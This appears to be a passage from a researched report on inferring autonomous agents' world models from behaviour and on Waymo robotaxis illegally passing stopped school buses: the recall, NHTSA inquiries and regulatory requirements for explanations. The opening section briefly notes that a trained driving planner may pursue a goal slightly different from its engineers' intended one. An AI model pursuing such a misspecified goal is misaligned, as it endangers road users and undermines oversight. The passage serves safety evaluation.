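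### Relaxing the assumptions, and adding new ones

Real agents may not meet the assumptions exactly. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the treatment example for agents with slightly inaccurate models, and for agents that pursue a goal of their own that only resembles the measured one:

| Assumption | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model fits the record exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
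| The model's probabilities may differ from the record by a total of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| When a treatment works, the agent's own goal counts it as a success at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The agent's goal could be anything | −1 | −1 |

Small departures weaken the bounds gradually, but if the goal is unknown, there are no bounds. This matters for driving because a planner that has learned to score well in training may be pursuing a slightly different goal from the one its engineers intended.

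Knowing more about causes narrows the bounds. If nothing hidden influenced both whether pedestrians wore vests and how safely they behaved, the old results for people in vests would apply to everyone. If the car's model also reflected this, passing would have an advantage of exactly 0.4, however rare vests used to be. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also narrow under a milder assumption, that no hidden influence remains after accounting for a third variable. In the vest example, that variable might be whether the pedestrian is a road worker.

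Experiments can replace such assumptions. If engineers had given vests to randomly chosen pedestrians during training, the car would have learned the effect of vests on their own. Bellot and colleagues prove that records from several such environments give tighter bounds than a record from one.

Other conditions are harder for vehicles to meet. The record must include every decision in every situation, but the record of a car that drives safely won't include swerving towards a cyclist. The bounds also assume unlimited data and no feedback between causes and effects, whereas a car and a pedestrian constantly react to each other. Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable in systems with feedback, so the percentages in the vest example are only an illustration, not a method for approving a car.

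However, the bounds cover every world model that fits the record, even far-fetched ones. Someone with good reason to think the second medical model unlikely could still make a useful, though uncertain, prediction. As an alternative, Bellot and colleagues discuss giving each possible model a probability based on the data, which yields a probability of harm instead of a strict limit.

### What further access adds

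An observer can learn more by giving an agent tasks than by watching it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the choices of an agent able to achieve many different long-term goals encode a model of its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that someone who knows the goals can extract that model by setting the agent tasks. The model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sub-goals in a row, so quadrupling n halves the error. The original proof assumed that the agent could observe its environment fully and that its choices involved no chance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions.

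The extraction method needs unlimited exact queries, but few investigators could give a robotaxi even thousands of unusual goals. If the goal is also unknown, *Math for AI safety* notes that behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the model, because many combinations of goal and model produce the same actions. A car that stops well short of a crossing may value pedestrians' safety highly, or it may overestimate how often they step out.

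The extracted model can also be wrong where the agent is not competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that a model can then account for the agent's behaviour without matching the real environment. It recommends checking the model against outside evidence, and says the main difficulty lies in rare events and in states that the agent must pass through to reach its goals.

Even direct access to a learned world model is not enough for reliable prediction if the training data contained too little variety. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that such a model can predict accurately while the agent behaves as usual but much less accurately for actions it rarely takes. If a car in the data always brakes when a gap closes, its model may predict the effects of braking well but those of steering badly. Recording different actions in similar situations reduces the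 error.

An engineer with the car's software can predict its next action without inferring a world model. The engineer can simulate pedestrians in vests, feed the scenes to the network and see whether the car passes or waits. The prediction is only as accurate as the simulation, which has to reproduce how people in vests behave, including those who are not road workers. But the engineer can study pedestrians separately, instead of guessing the car's model. An outside investigator who has only recordings can't run this test, and has to work within the bounds or ask the manufacturer to run it.

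## Waymo and stopped school buses: what regulators can ask to have explained

A road safety regulator is also an outsider, but it can legally require a manufacturer to hand over records and explain them. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used this power after Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back.

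### From the first investigation to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It had a report of only this incident but thought earlier ones were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

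In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses filmed more cases. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo about 19 of them, and whether it planned a recall, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the company refused.

Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It had already installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November, so no car had to go to a workshop.

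Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported five more incidents in Austin in November, after the update. But School Transportation News dates these five from a letter Waymo sent on 5 November, when the update had only begun, so some cars may still have had the old software. Old software can't explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026. By then the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

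On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the remedy was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the filing keeps the total secret. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the remedy failed.

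### Waymo's explanation

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In outline, the fault worked like this:

1. The car stopped or slowed for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users intended to do.
3. It wrongly concluded from this that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
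4. It gave getting out of the way priority over staying still, and the car drove on.

The cars already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles. According to Waymo, the trouble started only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the cars received in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and by Waymo's account this change exposed a weakness in the planner.

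The explanation is specific enough to test, but it covers only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* gives a count starting in August, and Education Week (2026) gives one for Atlanta starting in May. Any incident before the August release must have had another cause.

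In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that the explanation does not match the videos. It requires that a car stops and then its software determines that it is in the way, but many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. Koopman suspects the cause is a change to end-to-end machine learning, while The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* suggests it is Waymo's attempt to make its cars more assertive. Neither Koopman nor The Verge has the internal records needed to check.

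Waymo at first gave a different explanation for the Atlanta incident, saying that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. The recall report's first known event happened on the same day, but the report doesn't name the city. If they are the same event, Waymo has attributed it once to what the car could see and once to what it predicted. Both explanations could be true, but the two problems would need different repairs.

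The public report leaves out what the software predicted the buses would do, how the prediction method changed, and why testing did not catch the fault. The form has a separate field for the cause, which Waymo left blank.

### A remote assistant's wrong answer

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented incident after the remedy, which happened in Austin on 12 January and involved a human remote assistant. Waymo's cars can send questions to these assistants, who give advice but do not steer.

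An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the assistant answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and none crashed.

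The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates this finding. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. It has not said what the assistant could see, why the software needed the assistant's answer, or whether the car had detected the lights itself. It is also unclear whether the car would have stayed stopped if the assistant had answered "Yes".

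In this incident, a person wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. On the known facts, that is a different fault from the one described in the recall. The remedy was meant to stop the software from moving off to avoid blocking a vehicle, so it could have worked as designed without preventing this incident.

### What happened, why, and whether the fix worked

Each of these questions needs different evidence:

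| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car do? | Video from the bus and the car, with the car's position and speed | Videos of many incidents, and official descriptions of two |
| Why did it do it? | The software version, what it detected and predicted, the planned paths, messages to and from remote assistants, and reruns with one thing changed | Waymo's short account in the recall report, and the question and answer of 12 January |
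| Did the fix remove the cause? | Reruns with and without the fix, the cause of each later incident, and the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus | NHTSA's statement that most incidents came later, and Waymo's statement about citations |

An engineer at Waymo could test the explanation by replacing only the prediction method in the August 2025 software with the earlier one, then rerunning the software on a recorded incident. If the car stays behind the stop arm, the new method probably caused the violation. To test the remedy, the engineer could do a second rerun with the new method but change the planner's priorities.

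Regulators would learn less from comparing the complete old and new versions, because the update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash had the same limitation.

Waymo's description of the remedy also leaves open whether the software still makes the wrong prediction. The updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. That change could prevent the violation without correcting the prediction, which could still affect the car's behaviour elsewhere, for example near a fire engine.

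The remedy may have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them happened after it. Suppose Waymo's cars committed 20 violations in 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses before the remedy, and 30 in 60,000 encounters afterwards. Then 60 per cent of the violations came after the remedy, but the rate fell from one in 500 to one in 2,000. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, so it may be able to calculate the real rates, which the public can't do without those numbers.

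Waymo's record of no citations since March is also hard to interpret. If its cars had met 30,000 stopped buses in that time without a violation, one could be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate was below about one in 10,000. But a car can pass a stopped bus without receiving a citation, as happened in the first event in the recall report. Cars also meet fewer stopped school buses in the summer, when schools close.

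### What NHTSA asked Waymo to explain

NHTSA's letter to Waymo of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, required, as well as video, a synchronised display of the car's planned paths and its predicted trajectories for other road users in every incident. It also asked for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision or potential traffic violation. If the video could not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of perception, planning or anything else that influenced the decision.

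Other questions covered the software version in each car, every relevant change since March 2020, the causes of each incident and the role of remote assistants. Failing to answer fully could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

This request is for records similar to those that made it possible to explain the Tempe crash. But the letter includes no test of whether an explanation reflects what actually caused the vehicle's behavior. Waymo's components also exchange embeddings, which people can't read directly, so a display of predicted trajectories may omit information that affected the plan. NHTSA would need reruns with controlled changes to check whether it does.

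The public may never see the answers, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. NHTSA asked for the same kind of explanation in a separate investigation into a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but has no readable text in the spaces for the answers.

### What the rules require

Many rules for automated vehicles rely on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table compares US federal rules, the UN's general regulation on automated driving systems, the EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, the EU's AI Act, and guidance on machine learning from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

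| Rules | Recording and reporting | Safety case | Explanation of individual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Standards for crash recorders where manufacturers fit them; reports of certain crashes | Not a condition of approval, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles | No general duty, but NHTSA can demand one in an investigation |
| UN regulation | Recording of important events, and reports on safety in use | Yes | No |
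| EU vehicle regulation | Recording of important events, and reports on safety in use | Safety documentation, which the approval authority assesses | No |
| EU AI Act | Logging for high-risk AI, but not directly for vehicles | Risk management and technical documentation, but not directly for vehicles | Not for a vehicle's driving decisions |
| EASA guidance | Recording and monitoring of AI systems in operation | Evidence that the system is trustworthy | Yes, where the user needs one |

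A conventional crash recorder in the United States stores data such as speed and braking, but not what the software predicted. A robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anything would not normally trigger the recorder. The incident may also go unreported under the federal reporting order, which covers crashes. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asked separately for video of incidents that Waymo did not have to report under that order.

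A UN working party approved the text of the general regulation in January 2026. It requires a manufacturer to argue that its system is safe, manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and monitor the vehicles in use. UN Regulation 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, requires a record of events such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over. This record can show whether the software was driving, but not why it chose a path. These UN rules apply only in countries that have adopted them, and the United States certifies vehicles under its own system.

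The EU regulation likewise requires manufacturers to describe how the system is designed to behave and how they manage its risks. An authority can question that description before approving the vehicle, but a description of the design would not necessarily explain what a learned model did in a particular case.

The AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to the EU's existing vehicle law. When the European Commission writes further vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including those on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a cyclist could not use it to find out why a car failed to brake.

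EASA goes furthest. Its 2024 guidance distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for users, such as pilots. Developers should identify which outputs need explaining to users and provide clear, relevant and timely explanations. This could apply to a single recommendation, such as a change of course. But the guidance isn't binding, and it covers AI that assists people or works with them, not fully autonomous aircraft. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

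### The case for explanations as safety evidence

Supporters of explanations can point out that a vehicle may behave well for a bad reason. In Motional's cyclist test, the car stopped every time, but only because a backup system overrode the planner, so counting safe stops would not have revealed the fault in the planner.

The school bus recall suggests a similar weakness. If Waymo's account is right, many successful stops before August 2025 depended on the software not concluding that the car was blocking the bus. Thousands of ordinary stops might never have led the software to that conclusion, but an engineer who knew about this dependence could have put a false "blocking the bus" signal into a simulated stop and checked whether the car waited.

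Explanations also affect how a company counts failures. To link the 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, Waymo had to judge what caused each one. If it judged wrongly, it could record a problem as solved while the same fault continued under another label.

In a safety case, Waymo might claim that its cars stay stopped until a school bus turns off its signals. An explanation can support this claim by listing the conditions that would make a car move sooner, including a wrong answer from a remote assistant, so that engineers can test each one. The engineers also need evidence that the list is complete, because they won't test a condition that it omits.

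### Why measured results still matter

The opposing position is that regulators should judge a vehicle mainly by what it does. In 2025, Waymo had a clear explanation for why its cars passed stopped school buses and a fix to match, yet the cars kept passing them. A regulator who had accepted the explanation as proof of safety would have ended the investigation too early.

Waymo cites measured results in its defence. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. According to Axios, Waymo also believed that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The injury-crash figure can't establish this because it covers all driving.

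Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, and that a good average does not excuse failures around school buses. He also points out that Waymo's cars drove most of their miles with earlier software. If a new release changes how the car predicts intentions, results from older versions may not reliably predict its behaviour.

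Koopman compares 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars in Austin with his estimate that only about 1 per cent of human drivers have a similar problem. But a robotaxi may drive all day and meet many more school buses than a private car, so violations per encounter would be a fairer measure. He also counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, although the recall report describes the same update.

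Regulators can suspend driving in a dangerous setting while engineers are still looking for the cause. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). In November, California ordered the company to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The incidents behind the recall and the order may have had different causes.
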